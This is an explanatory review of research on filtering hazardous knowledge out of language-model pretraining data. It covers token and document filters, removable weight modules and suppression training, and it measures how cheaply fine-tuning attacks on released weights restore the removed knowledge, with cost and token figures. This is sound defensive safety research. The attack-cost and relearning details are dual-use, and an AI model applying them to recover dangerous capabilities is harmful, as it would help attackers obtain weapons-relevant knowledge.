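Keeping dangerous knowledge out during pretraining makes it more expensive to teach the model that knowledge later, but not impossible. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on hazardous papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, and report substantial resistance throughout. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining failed within several hundred steps. But the researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone equipped to run 100 could run thousands more at little extra cost.

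Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run costs about $50, assuming the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting suitable text to be the harder part, and note that producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000.

If the missing data is public, fine-tuning on it can restore the knowledge cheaply. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein models, which learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text. They removed viral proteins from the training data, then fine-tuned the trained models on the missing sequences. This restored almost all the lost performance and cost at most about $80, for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The cost rose with model size, so it could become a serious obstacle for much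 larger models.

If a model must be trained on a lot of new text before it shows a capability, its weights probably didn't contain that capability beforehand, so no prompt is likely to have drawn it out. If a little training is enough, the result is harder to interpret, because a capable model may quickly learn something it never knew.

### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter keeps or discards each text whole. Suppose an article about greenhouse farming has 1,000 tokens, of which 30 describe a dangerous microbe. The filter can remove those 30 only by also discarding the 970 useful ones. A filter that works on single tokens can remove the 30 and keep the rest.

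Rathi and Radford tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as a related subject worth keeping. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. For each text, they trained on the penalty

$$L=\sum_i m_i\,\ell(x_i\mid x_{<i}),$$

where $\ell$ is the usual penalty for giving the next token $x_i$ a low probability, and $m_i$ is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others. In one version, the model still read the medical tokens as context but never learned to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them, which hid the information completely but left gaps in the text.

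The method needs a label for every token, and the label depends on context, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford first labelled a sample using a sparse autoencoder. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or if it weakly activated one and was next to medical tokens. They then trained a much smaller classifier, which needs less compute, to label the whole corpus.

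In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. In the 1.8-billion-parameter model, replacing medical tokens left the model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Document filtering left it about as good as one trained with roughly 1/30 of the compute. The model with token filtering also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

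The factor of 7,000 measures how far behind the model starts, and fine-tuning it to catch up takes much less compute than one would expect from that figure. To match the unfiltered model on medical text, the model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model treated with RMU, while the model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many.

One objection to filtering is that a model may have to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary ones. But the model trained after document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

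Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It was poor at telling one medical field from another, so a developer could not easily train it to refuse questions about infectious disease while answering those about neurology.

Filtering is sensitive to labeling errors. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the labels, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but the model then loses more general ability and needs more training to make up for it.

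### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Shilov and colleagues looked for a method that still works when some unwanted documents go undetected. They had the model store what it learned from the unwanted text in a small set of reserved weights, rather than discarding the text, and deleted those weights after training.

The researchers tested this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units. Training on articles labeled as biology changed only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. Training on the remaining articles updated all the weights.

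Some of those remaining articles also contained biology. Once the reserved weights began to specialise, however, unlabelled text on the unwanted subject also changed mostly those weights. Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge and leaving 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the number left unlabelled.

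The model was also slow to relearn biology. To match the ordinary model's performance on biology articles, an attacker had to fine-tune it on 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after RMU and 85 to 92 million after document filtering. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. Relearning therefore took about two thirds as much biology text as the ordinary model had seen, which is good evidence that little biology knowledge remained. The method slowed general learning by about 6%.

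Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects. They add a removable module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer could run the full model for approved virologists and leave the virology module out of the public version. If the public can download the model, the module must be deleted, not just switched off, because switching it back on restores the capability.

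In models with up to 5 billion parameters, the modules worked about as well as filtering when the labels were complete, and they worked better when half the labels were missing. With half missing, an 800-million-parameter model with the modules performed on the removed subjects like an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, compared with 85% for filtering. A model at 60% still has a good deal of ability, and the fine-tuning attacks used only about half a million tokens per subject. Roland and colleagues say that an attacker with more text or computing power should expect to recover some of the lost ability.

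### Training against the unwanted text

Filtering removes text about a subject but doesn't train the model away from it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to do this by having Claude rewrite hazardous papers with false information and mixing the results into the last stage of training. They found no compelling benefit, and the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that text resembling real biology helped the models guess.

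Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used the genuine documents that a filter had removed and trained the model to predict them badly. Let $\theta$ be the weights, $\eta$ the size of an ordinary training step and $\nabla\ell$ the gradient of the prediction penalty. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla\ell(\text{ordinary text}),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+c\,\eta\,\nabla\ell(\text{medical text}).$$

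Training takes one step of the second kind after every 50 of the first. The constant $c$ was 5 in the smaller models and 3 in the largest. Glarou and Jaggi call this method suppression during pretraining, although the filter has already kept out most of the medical knowledge, so there is less to suppress than in a model that learned the subject first.

The researchers again used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They ranked educational web pages by medical content, removed the top 20% of the corpus and trained against the top 5%. They then fine-tuned each model on articles from PubMed, a medical database, until it predicted other PubMed articles as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows results for models with 1.03 billion parameters. The two question columns show how much each model's penalty on correct answers exceeded that of the unfiltered model before fine-tuning,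 so higher numbers are worse.

| Method | Medical questions | Biology questions | PubMed tokens needed (millions) | Relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 | 1.47 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 | 2.16 |
| Document filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 | 20.36 |

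With suppression, an attacker needed about 20 times as much text, and suppression harmed the model's knowledge of biology less than RMU or token filtering did. Its advantage grew with model size, starting at 3 times the figure for filtering in a model with 113 million parameters. RMU's advantage stayed between 1.3 and 1.5 times at every size.

The RMU model did worst on medical questions before the attack but recovered almost as quickly as the model with filtering alone. One variant of suppression, which shared the optimiser's running record between the two kinds of step, also did much worse at first, but nearly all of that difference disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. A model's performance at release is therefore a poor guide to how long the effect will last.

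All these barriers are low in absolute terms. The largest model's pretraining used roughly 20 billion tokens, and 2.09 million is about 0.01% of that. The 0.10 million tokens needed after filtering alone would fill one book.

One book is too little to teach medicine, so the PubMed measure probably captures something besides medical knowledge. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so a filtered model may be able to match it on PubMed partly by learning how medical articles are written. In a longer attack, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone, well after it had caught up on PubMed text. The same doubt applies to Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning figures, which also rely on PubMed, but less to the Wikipedia experiment, where the ordinary model had trained on the same kind of article used in the test.

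Glarou and Jaggi studied only an attacker who has the model's weights, and every defence they tested failed within that attacker's budget. They did not try to draw out medical knowledge with prompts.

### Where missing knowledge is not enough

Dangerous and useful knowledge often overlap. Making a vaccine and making a biological weapon draw on some of the same facts, and Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to separate the two kinds of knowledge cleanly. It is also unclear which text to remove. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities. A filter that looks for hazardous subjects may miss text that teaches a dangerous skill without mentioning those subjects.

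Other harms need no special knowledge. For example, almost any model that can write a letter can write a threatening one. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data, and a few examples in the prompt could make them behave harmfully. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. To prevent these, developers still depend on refusal training or on filters outside the model.

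A model with a search tool can look up what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can give a model such a tool could also search for themselves, so the model would probably add little. This argument is persuasive for a fact in the summary of one paper, which is what their test with passages involved. It is less persuasive for a project that requires reading and combining hundreds of papers, where the reading is most of the work.

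A capable model might also infer missing facts, or learn a lot from the few documents the filter misses. Rathi and Radford say that filtering might become more effective as models grow to some size and less effective beyond it. They add that a model working out a forbidden subject step by step would write a great deal of reasoning, giving a monitor more chances to notice.

The protein models provide a little evidence on this. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data, the 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly at those families, so it had not learned about them from the others. But fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory data about non-viral proteins improved its predictions about mutations in viral proteins. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score, without any of the data the filter had excluded.

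All these experiments used models that are small by current standards, and the evidence conflicts on how well the methods will work in larger ones. Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Glarou and Jaggi all find that their methods work better in larger models. But Shilov and colleagues cite data-poisoning research in which the number of harmful documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If the same is true of hazardous knowledge, a larger training corpus will need a more accurate filter, because the same error rate lets more documents through.

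### What developers say they filter

Some developers of biological models describe their filters precisely. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins.

Developers of general language models say less about filtering. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the pretraining data of an open-weight model for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). The article also reports that OpenAI hinted it had filtered data for GPT-4o, a closed model. Maiwald and colleagues describe filtering as widely used in production models and cite reports on Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3.

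In Anthropic experiments reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data and trained models from scratch on the rest. The models kept their useful abilities, and their advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by about a third, so most of that advantage remained.

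In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that no leading developer had given precise details of what it filtered, how much it filtered, what methods it used, or how it checked the results. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that the companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it". She attributed their silence to competition and concern about copyright. Without those details, an outsider would have to fine-tune a released model to find out whether it lacks dangerous knowledge or has only been trained to refuse requests for it.
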